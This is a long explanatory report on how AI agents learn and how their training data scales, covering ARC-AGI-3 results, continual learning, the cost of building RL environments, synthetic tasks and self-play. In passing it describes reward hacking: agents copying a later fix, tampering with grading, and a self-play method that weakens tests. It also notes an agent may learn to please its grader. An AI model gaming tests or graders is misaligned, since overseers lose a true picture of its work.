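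When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and found that models often worked out what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked. Scores then rose very quickly. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

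| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns of scores differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI found that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The weights were the same, so much of the model's apparent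 inability to learn came from losing its earlier reasoning and moves. With GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Across reasoning settings, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, accepts such general settings as fair but rejects harnesses built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A specialised harness can itself supply much of the learning procedure. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, though the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better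 result. Such methods do not always work across games. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception held the earlier models back, because a model receives the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation disputes this, citing the Duke result, in which the model solved the game from the same numbers. But the Duke harness also let the model run code on its past observations, which may have helped it perceive as well as plan, so the result doesn't show which of the two had limited the earlier models.

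By the benchmark's measure, the best models now learn these games with less experience than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected them to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

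GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score doesn't account for the model's running cost or for what it learned beforehand. Gemini 3 knew which colour each number stood for without being told, so the foundation believes that companies trained models heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. It made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make such preparation less useful, but practice on thousands of similar games could still help. The games are also short and fully predictable, and each has a definite way to win. An agent that learns one in 50 moves shows that it can form and test simple theories quickly, which is only part of learning a job.

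### Whether models learn worse than people

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and later has the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, and that this is why they can score highly on tests and still make baffling mistakes at work.

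Spending on training data fits this view. A commenter on the forum post *we run out of data in 2028-2031* compares current practice with the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge by hand. Companies now pay specialists for detailed records of their work, and the commenter takes this as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because companies would also buy such records if they were the cheapest way to improve a model that could learn without them.

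One objection to comparing how quickly people and models learn is that people have a head start. A 16-year-old may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but has already spent more than 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, with a brain that evolved to do these things. On this view, pretraining is the model's equivalent of evolution and childhood, so a fair comparison would count only the training that comes after it.

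Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and walking, but he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. The small size of the human genome supports his argument. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. A large model's weights take up a thousand times as much space. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on a large store of facts, though it could have passed on a good learning procedure and some useful assumptions about the world.

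Childhood experience is harder to compare. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while a large language model trains on more than 10 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. The human advantage in learning from less data may be smaller than 100,000-fold, because the child also learns from sight, touch and the results of its own actions, and nobody knows how many words that experience is worth.

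Sutskever's claim is too broad, given the ARC-AGI-3 results. The best models needed fewer actions than people in short, unfamiliar games where both could use everything they already knew. The claim is more convincing for skills that take long practice and can't be conveyed in notes. A strong chess player can't make a beginner strong with a page of advice, because much of the skill is in recognising thousands of positions at a glance. A model could show human sample efficiency on such a skill by reaching grandmaster strength from a grandmaster's lifetime of games, without having studied chess before. Forethought expects models to remain less sample-efficient than people even when they match people at AI research overall, with their greater speed, numbers and knowledge making up the difference.

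### Learning after training ends

Most language models stop changing once their developer releases them, and Sutton finds it strange to call such a system an expert. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows about the world is therefore a rough approximation, and one that is good for one part of the world will be poor for another. So an agent does best if it keeps adjusting to the part it is in, however much it was trained beforehand.

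Simply continuing to train a model on each new experience causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old knowledge. Suppose a model with two weights predicts how long a bug will take to fix. One weight is a base time of 1 hour, and the other adds 1 hour if the bug involves a database. The predictions are correct for ordinary bugs, but then a database bug takes 3 hours instead of the predicted 2. Both weights contributed to that prediction, so standard training raises each by half an hour. The model now correctly predicts 3 hours for database bugs, but it also predicts 1.5 hours for ordinary bugs, which still take 1 hour.

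Sutton's main remedy is to give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those step sizes. A step size determines how far a weight moves in response to an error. If the base time had a step size near zero, training would raise only the extra time, from 1 hour to 2. The model would then predict 3 hours for database bugs and still 1 hour for ordinary ones. In a large network, most weights would have tiny step sizes, and new experience would update only the few that needed to change.

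Long training causes another problem, called loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In experiments that Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, a network learned to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler model would achieve. A network starts with random weights, which give it a variety of features to build on, and training uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation restores it by regularly giving fresh random weights to a few of the least useful units. Ordinary training then strengthens the new units that help. In the experiments, this method kept the network able to learn.

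The published evidence does not fully support Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Continual backpropagation deals with loss of plasticity, but a network that remains good at learning can still forget what it knew. Oak Lab hopes to combine continual backpropagation with learned step sizes over the next couple of years. Javed says developers could not apply these methods to an existing language model, because the model has to learn its step sizes alongside its knowledge. They would have to train a new one from the start, at great expense and before anyone knows whether the methods work at that scale.

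### Notes, long contexts and retraining

The big world hypothesis is a good argument that agents must keep adapting, but adapting does not have to mean changing the weights. An agent can keep a long context, write notes for later or wait for its developer to train the next version. The best ARC-AGI-3 agents learned entirely through their contexts. They also learned a model of how a world works and then planned with it, which Sutton describes as missing from the field. With access to a programming tool, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. This is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's results, since it used ideas that people had already worked out, such as search and coordinates.

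An agent that uses 100,000 tokens on each bug fix would fill a context window of a million tokens after ten fixes. At five fixes a day, it would use 125 million tokens over 250 working days, and its notes would have to condense these to less than 1% of their length to fit in the window. Such notes may be enough to record facts, such as which team owns which file, but they are probably much less adequate for capturing the familiarity that lets an experienced engineer sense where a fault is likely to be.

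*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether agents improve over a long series of puzzles. It used Kimi K3.1 Pro with several kinds of memory and compared each with the same system after wiping its memory. On ARC-AGI-2, which consists of single puzzles instead of games, a library of saved programs solved 99% of repeated puzzles on 3% of the budget. Written guidance from an expert cut the cost of familiar puzzles by about two-thirds. Neither reduced the cost of puzzles the system had not seen. An ordinary agent harness that kept its own notes showed no measurable gain, even on the series itself.

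These memories stored answers without making the agent better at solving puzzles in general. This is only mild evidence against the view that notes can replace learning in the weights. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 deliberately made every puzzle different, so there was little for any memory to carry over, whereas two bugs in the same codebase often have a lot in common. The comparison also lacks an agent that updates its weights on the same series, and such an agent might have done no better.

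Retraining can put new experience into the weights without a new algorithm. Developers avoid much of the forgetting by mixing old data with new and updating on large batches instead of single examples. Javed's example is the coding company Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model with data from many users. But every user gets the same update, so someone who wants the model to learn the habits of one small team has to compete, as Javed puts it, with 100,000 other people. A developer could instead fine-tune a separate copy for each large customer, and Forethought expects companies to make exclusive deals of this kind.

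Separately trained copies of a model would suit a bank with thousands of employees and years of records better than a team of five, whose few weeks of work may contain too little data for today's training methods. Retraining also takes time. If a supplier changes its ordering system on Monday, an agent that can write itself a note may adapt the same day, while one that relies on retraining will keep making the same mistake until the next training run is done. Notes are therefore better for isolated facts that change quickly, and retraining is better for habits that many users share. Neither works well for a skill that only one small team needs and nobody can write down. For such skills, a way to update the weights from fewer examples would help most.

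## What it means for agent data to scale

A developer who wants a better bug-fixing agent could run more attempts at the bugs it already has, collect more bugs, or put the agent to work on a different kind of system, such as a failing database. People call all three "scaling data", but each may teach an agent something different. Some are also much scarcer than others, so whether data is running out depends on the kind of data.

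### Text, trajectories, tasks and environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as an executable set of rules:

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

S is the set of states the system can be in, A is the set of actions the agent can take, and T defines how each action changes the state. O is the set of possible observations, Ω determines which observation the agent gets in each state, and Y is the feedback, such as test results. A task sets a goal and starting conditions but does not change these rules.

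| Unit | Example for an agent that repairs web servers | What more of it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A manual for the server software | Language and knowledge |
| Trajectory | The record of one attempt to restart a server | Skill at the tasks already in the collection |
| Task | "The site is down. Get it running", with a test | Range of goals the agent can reach under the same rules |
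| Environment | A computer with its commands and their effects | Ability to cope when the rules change |

Each environment contains tasks, and each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, so an environment with 200 tasks and 64 attempts at each produces 12,800 trajectories. A developer can double that number just by paying for more compute, but doubling the number of environments requires building new ones.

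On this definition, an environment is new only if the agent could notice the difference. If two simulated shops store their orders differently but respond identically to everything the agent does, they count as one environment. Stocking a shop with new products changes only its content. But a shop where orders become final after ten minutes is a new environment, because an agent that used to order first and correct mistakes later has to change its approach. The definition also treats tools as part of the environment, so the 18 harnesses in Bai and colleagues' experiment were, in effect, 18 slightly different environments.

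The definition is harder to apply to code. If a repository's files are starting conditions, thousands of repositories on the same operating system are thousands of tasks in one environment. But many people in the industry call each repository an environment, and Barber and Denain note that nobody has standardised the terms. *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that provides infrastructure for training agents, refers to more than 365,000 "environments" in its title but calls them tasks in its text. They cover software engineering, command-line work and web search, so under the stricter definition they might amount to about three environments.

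### More attempts or more environments

Suppose one agent succeeds at 90% of tasks in the simulated shop where it trained but only 20% in each of nine shops with different rules. A second agent succeeds at 70% in all ten. Training on more tasks in the original shop favours the first agent, because only success in that shop counts. But the first agent's average success rate across the ten shops is 27%, compared with 70% for the second.

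More trajectories in one shop show more precisely which actions work there, but they contain no examples of the rules changing. An agent can therefore earn as much reward by memorising that shop's rules as by learning how to discover a shop's rules, and memorising is probably easier. When the rules differ between attempts, memorised habits fail, and RL can reward agents for testing what their actions do.

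Zhang and colleagues argue for this position without testing it experimentally. The harness experiment supports their position for small changes in the rules, but Xi and colleagues' results from training in several environments were mixed. Zhang and colleagues accept that variety matters less for an agent that will always work in the same stable software. For such an agent, they suggest building close variants of the target environment, with different layouts or records.

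### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought divides data shortages in another way, which it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- Quantity means more data of a kind the developer already has. For a coding agent, this could be more coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
- Quality means data that teaches the same skills at a higher level, such as harder coding environments. Removing poor examples also raises average quality.
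- Coverage means data on skills that are missing altogether. A developer might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

Collecting more of the same data does not fill gaps in what it covers. A finished spreadsheet contains the final formulas, but it doesn't show how the analyst noticed that two revenue figures disagreed and worked out which to trust, and a million more spreadsheets wouldn't show this either. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, which would help fill this gap.

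Recording people at work could improve coverage quickly. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. For a job with five tasks a day and 250 working days a year, that is about 375,000 trajectories. This is far more than a person needs, but it may be too few for current training methods if they need millions of trajectories per job. Forethought expects future learning procedures to make that amount sufficient. Getting permission may be harder than making the recordings, because many companies regard their private data as their main advantage over competitors.

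Data quality is easiest to improve while it is below the level of the best human experts, because developers can filter out bad data and pay experts for better demonstrations. Above that level, there are no better human examples to collect. Quality can still improve, because experts can set problems they can't solve themselves and check the answers, but Forethought expects each improvement to take more work.

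### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. The paper projects, with 80% confidence, that language models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

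In 2022, the group had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That was too early for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Researchers also found that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by a further two to five.

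Late 2026 is within the forecast window, but published training-set sizes are still well below the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining two models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, about 11% of that estimate, though other companies may use more. Villalobos and colleagues also calculated that the stock could support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than one five-hundredth as many. Text may therefore last longer than the central forecast implies, although developers use it up faster when they train small models on extra text to reduce running costs.

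Pretraining would keep improving for a time after the supply of new text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that making models larger while the data stays fixed could help as much as using up to 100 times more compute, before the gains level off. A model that sees the same passages many times can memorise them instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on a fixed body of text and reduced its prediction error from 3.88 to 3.42 by adding a much stronger penalty on large weights. Hiding random words in the input during part of the training helped further, by as much as having about 1.3 times more text.

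Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text harmed larger models more, whereas under a standard formula for planning training runs, the harm is the same at every model size. Their experiments used at most 400 million different tokens, about 1/80,000 of DeepSeek's total, so the exact gains may not hold for commercial models.

Forethought believes that a shortage of text is already reducing the benefit of more pretraining, but that RL and other new techniques kept overall progress from slowing in 2025. RL needs tasks and environments, which people usually have to build.

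### How developers build environments

Specialist start-ups and data suppliers such as Surge and Turing build environments for AI companies, which also build their own. Barber and Denain's interviewees described copies of Airbnb, where an agent might look for the cheapest two-bedroom flat on given dates, and of the Bloomberg terminal, where it might calculate several companies' growth rates. Environments for mathematics and programming came first, but demand is growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

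Jiaxin Zhang's review *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) explains the construction with two examples. To make a server-repair task, a builder starts with a working web service inside a container, a packaged computer system that can restart from the same state for every attempt. The builder breaks a configuration file, confirms that the service has stopped responding, and writes a hidden test that passes only when the service responds again.

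Building a task around a product return in a shop takes more work. It needs a database of orders, a written returns policy, tools for finding orders and issuing refunds, and a simulated customer. The grader has to check that the agent gave the customer the right information and left the database in the correct state. If the simulated customer behaves wrongly, an agent may fail despite doing its job well.

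Poor copies of real software are a common problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders use AI to produce websites quickly, and that the results are buggy and useless for training. An agent that practises on an online shop with a broken price filter may learn to work around a fault that real shops don't have.

### What makes a task useful

Interviewees said the most important quality of a task is that its grader resists reward hacking. For example, a repository's history may include the later change that fixed the bug, and an agent can copy it. Some public collections leave the grading tests where the agent can read them. Prime Intellect hides the tests until scoring begins but warns that an agent may still find a way to interfere with grading that runs on the same system.

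A task must also be possible for the current model. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. So whether the model can learn from a hard task depends partly on how many attempts the developer can run. When no attempt succeeds, the task itself may be impossible, so some builders ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

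Collections need tasks of varying difficulty because the tasks a model can solve change as it trains. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since training on the easier ones can help the model start to solve the hardest. Developers might stop using a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* measures the learning signal by the variance of the score, p(1 − p), which is highest at a pass rate of 50%. A task at 70% provides a signal of 0.21, about ten times the 0.02 from a task at 2%. Dropping the task at 70% therefore makes sense only if developers also consider which new skills the model can learn from it.

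Many available tasks do not meet basic standards. Prime Intellect checked several public collections by running their tests without any fix, which should make them fail, and again with the original developers' fix, which should make them pass. It repeated failed runs up to ten times to find tests that gave inconsistent results.

| Collection | Tasks before checks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
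| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Overall, about half of these tasks survived. The checks cannot find tests that are too strict, because the original fix always passes them.

People who build tasks for a living described quality control as the main obstacle to making more. They can find experts fairly easily, but have more trouble managing them, keeping them motivated and making sure they don't hand in work written by a language model.

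### What a task costs

Most prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, but rare and complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000. If the Slack copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply prices by four or five.

Training on a task may cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. The figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, who were projecting costs about a year ahead:

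500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

For August 2025, when attempts at difficult tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480. The result is equally sensitive to the number of attempts. Erdil and colleagues took 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 answers per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the projection to $600. The $15 is the price customers paid for Grok 4's output, and a company may spend much less to run its own model.

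Erdil and colleagues use the estimate to argue that cheap tasks are a false economy. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000, and would spend $2,400 on compute for either. The totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the cheap task is better value only if it improves the model at least 74% as much as the expensive one. If compute cost only $100, that threshold would fall to 18%. The argument holds as long as more expensive tasks are better. Erdil and colleagues predicted that leading companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard a few months later were still lower.

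Prime Intellect's collection gives an idea of what these prices would mean for a very large set of tasks.

| Cost | Per task | For 365,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Building, at the low price | $200 | $73 million |
| Building, at the high price | $2,000 | $730 million |
| Training compute | $2,400 | $876 million |

Building the tasks and training on them would cost between $949 million and $1.6 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, so a leading company could afford the total. It is 5% to 8% of the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026.

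The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody built these tasks at those prices. Prime Intellect mostly gathered existing open collections. Nearly a quarter of the tasks come from SWE-smith, which creates them automatically by putting bugs into working code, and more than a third are search questions. The total also includes benchmarks meant for testing and tasks that failed the company's own checks. The compute estimate assumes a large commercial model, but Prime Intellect trained a smaller one on Scale-SWE in two days with six servers. If each server had eight chips and each chip cost $3 an hour, that run cost about $7,000. At $2,400 per task, the 17,202 tasks in Scale-SWE would cost $41 million to build, although the run may not have used them all.

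A developer may also need far fewer tasks. Surge trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts, which improved its results on six outside benchmarks. At the interview prices, those tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million.

### Mechanize's case for richer environments

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), by Mechanize's founders, argues that "Good RL environments are the bottleneck". In their view, models have mastered the basics but struggle with long jobs because their training rewards them for much simpler tasks. Coding agents, for example, learn mainly to pass simple tests, which don't check whether a system will keep running when a machine fails, resist an attack or handle ten times as many users. To train an agent to replace an infrastructure engineer, an environment would need to test all of this. Besiroglu and colleagues think building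 such environments requires full-time specialists working for months, because much of what an expert knows has never been written down.

Their example compares AlphaGo Zero with the language model GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce code. They attribute the difference mainly to training data. The example is good evidence that extensive practice in one environment does not produce a broad system. But GPT-3 got its breadth from text, so the example does not show that building more environments would make RL systems broader.

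Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells what it says is scarce, but there is some independent support for it. Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that good tasks are hard to produce in large numbers, though many of them sell environments too. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also say that a lack of diverse and reliable environments limits agent training, but they address this by generating 1,000 environments automatically.

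### A separate environment for every job

The main objection is that an agent that generalised well would not need a custom environment for each job. A new lawyer can join a firm and learn from real cases, without first practising in a simulation of that firm. Besiroglu and colleagues largely concede this when they write that custom environments are necessary until AIs "can learn through real-world trial and error like humans do". On this view, developers need so many environments because agents generalise poorly, and a better learning procedure would remove most of that need. Forethought similarly argues that if RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build environments that cover most parts of AI research.

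People also use artificial practice, such as flight simulators for pilots and invented cases for law students. The objection therefore depends on how many environments agents need, and plausible answers lead to very different costs. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, each needs 1,000 tasks, and each task costs $2,000 to build and $2,400 to train on. The total is $4.4 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. If every occupation needed separate tasks for each of 1,000 employers, because their software and procedures differ, the total would be $4.4 trillion. For Mechanize's approach to be practical, agents would have to generalise between employers, but not necessarily between occupations.

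Mechanize's best reply is that rich and varied environments could themselves improve generalisation, as Zhang and colleagues expect. An agent that has learned to work in hundreds of companies' systems may need little practice in the next company's. If so, the agent should need fewer tasks to reach a given pass rate with each new employer. If that number stayed the same, the agent would be learning each workplace separately, and the objection would be right.

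Agent-World is a project that trains agents in machine-made environments. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that its average score across four areas roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. A few hundred environments may be enough to teach most of what variety can teach, in which case developers would need far fewer than one per job. But the later environments may also have been too similar to the earlier ones to add much, in which case the plateau would be weak evidence of what carefully built environments could do.

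## Data made by machines and data from the physical world

People charge hundreds or thousands of dollars to build one training task. If models could build the tasks themselves, the supply of agent data might grow as fast as computing power, and its quality might improve as the models do. Developers are trying this by having models write tasks together with graders, set themselves problems to solve, and imitate environments that are slow or costly to run. Companies also turn records of real use into new tasks.

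### Tasks written by models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek had an agent build tasks without human authors. One of its examples is trip planning:

1. The agent searches the web for hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores what it finds in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks answers. The solving program may use only the tools, so it can't read the database directly.
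4. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects one of the two programs. It then makes the task harder in stages, adding tools where necessary.

The finished task is to plan a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must cost less than 350 yuan, and the rules are looser for cheaper hotels. In a city with 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions, there are almost 1.5 million ways to fill a single day, but checking a completed plan takes only a few dozen comparisons.

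DeepSeek discarded synthetic tasks that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were hard even for the model that had produced them. It solved 12% of a sample of 50 on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. RL on the synthetic tasks alone improved the model on three outside tests of tool use. RL on only search and programming tasks did not, so the model learned something from the synthetic tasks that it did not learn from the others. The synthetic tasks made up about 5% of DeepSeek's roughly 85,000 agent tasks, most of which used real tools.

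For a 2026 successor, DeepSeek trained the model to build better tasks, rewarding it for ones that were difficult and free of errors. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several agents now design each programming task, set up the software and tests, attempt the task, and look for mistakes or ways to cheat. DeepSeek used no new training algorithm and credits its data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage. That is the company's own judgement, and the model's scores also rose as DeepSeek used more compute for RL.

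*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how model performance changes as the number of synthetic training tasks grows. Models wrote 112,686 office tasks covering 612 occupations, and a strong model, GLM-5.3, carried them out. The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate recordings of its work. The table gives one model's Elo rating on GDPval-AA, which compares pairs of models on professional work.

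| Training tasks | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 879 |
| 5,000 | 1,326 |
| 30,000 | 1,483 |
| 75,000 | 1,552 |
| 110,000 | 1,565 |

By the usual Elo formula, the model trained on 5,000 tasks would beat the untrained one in about 93% of comparisons, while the model trained on 110,000 would beat the one trained on 75,000 in only 52%. The teacher, GLM-5.3, may have caused much of this levelling off. It scores 1,646, so its students had little room to improve, and when a weaker teacher did the same 30,000 tasks, its student scored 235 points lower. The experiment used only imitation, so RL on the same tasks might level off later.

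At the top of this curve, improving the tasks helped more than adding more of them. In the first version of the method, a third of the tasks had files that contradicted one another. Zeng and colleagues then had the model map which facts each answer depended on, and repaired faults that appeared when an agent tried the task. With the number of tasks held at 5,000, these changes cut the share with contradictory files to 5% and raised the student's rating by 81 points.

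### Self-play

In self-play, a model sets problems for itself and learns from solving them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to short Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, input or output from the other two, for example by finding an input that makes the program produce a given output. The computer checks the answer by running the program, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

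Training must also reward the model for setting useful problems. For each problem, Absolute Zero gives it a reward of 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher version of this reward for software bugs.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in Self-Play SWE-RL |
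|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.80 |

Both rules give the highest reward for problems that the model can only just solve. With Absolute Zero, coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively on tests of mathematics and programming. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from human text and code.

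In Wei and colleagues' version, the model plants a bug in a real repository and then tries to repair it. To plant the bug, it removes code or undoes an old change, then weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch the fault. The repairing agent sees only the removed test conditions and has to satisfy them. Failed repairs are reused as new bugs, which resemble the mistakes the model makes naturally.

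This self-play raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The same model gained less from RL on human-written bug reports and tests for the same repositories. The result is impressive because both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play never used.

Rewarding the model for any valid bug, regardless of its difficulty, worked almost as well as the elaborate reward. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate is too noisy to learn from.

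In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that self-play often gives an agent nothing to learn from. They planted bugs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair and looked at 63 groups of four attempts. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in three, so 79% of the groups had no difference in outcome for GRPO to learn from. A stronger teacher model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. They therefore trained the Qwen model to imitate the teacher on bugs that Qwen never fixed, and used RL on those it now fixed sometimes. They began with 101 real issues.

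| | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play alone | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with a teacher's examples | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

On SWE-bench Pro, self-play alone added 1.4 points, about as much as scores varied between test runs. Wei and colleagues gained far more, possibly because they started from a model that had not yet been through RL, whereas Liang and colleagues started from a finished commercial release. SWE-growth also used a stronger model as a teacher. A leading developer has no stronger model to use, so the result is weaker evidence that growth can continue without limit. A similarly strong model that solves different bugs might still help.

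### Learned simulators

Some environments are too slow, expensive or risky for an agent to practise in. For example, an agent learning to shop on a real website would place real orders. A learned simulator is a model that predicts how the environment would respond to each action, so the agent can practise without acting in the real environment.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built a text simulator called DreamGym. They had a language model explain why each action in recorded trajectories from real environments led to what followed. They then trained the simulator to reproduce both the explanation and the result. For a shopping site, it describes the buttons and products on the next page but omits the underlying code. It uses the history of the attempt and similar recorded cases to keep its predictions consistent. The simulator also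 judges whether the agent has succeeded and writes harder variations of tasks that the agent only sometimes completes.

On WebArena, a set of simulated websites that is poorly suited to RL, agents trained in DreamGym did more than 30% better than any other method tested. In environments where ordinary RL was possible but costly, they matched its performance without any real interaction during RL. Perhaps the most useful result is that agents trained first in DreamGym and then in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real one, with less than a tenth of the real data.

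*SIMA 2* (2025) extends the idea to three-dimensional worlds. The agent, which Google DeepMind built on the Gemini language model, plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. To let it improve without human players, DeepMind had one copy of Gemini suggest tasks, such as gathering berries, and another score the video of each attempt out of 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

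In ASKA, a survival game it had not trained on, SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, where success meant a score of 50 or more from Gemini. After several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. But Gemini's scores were used both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini scores highly rather than from playing better. In a separate, more convincing test, people gave the improved agent instructions for advancing through the game, and it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

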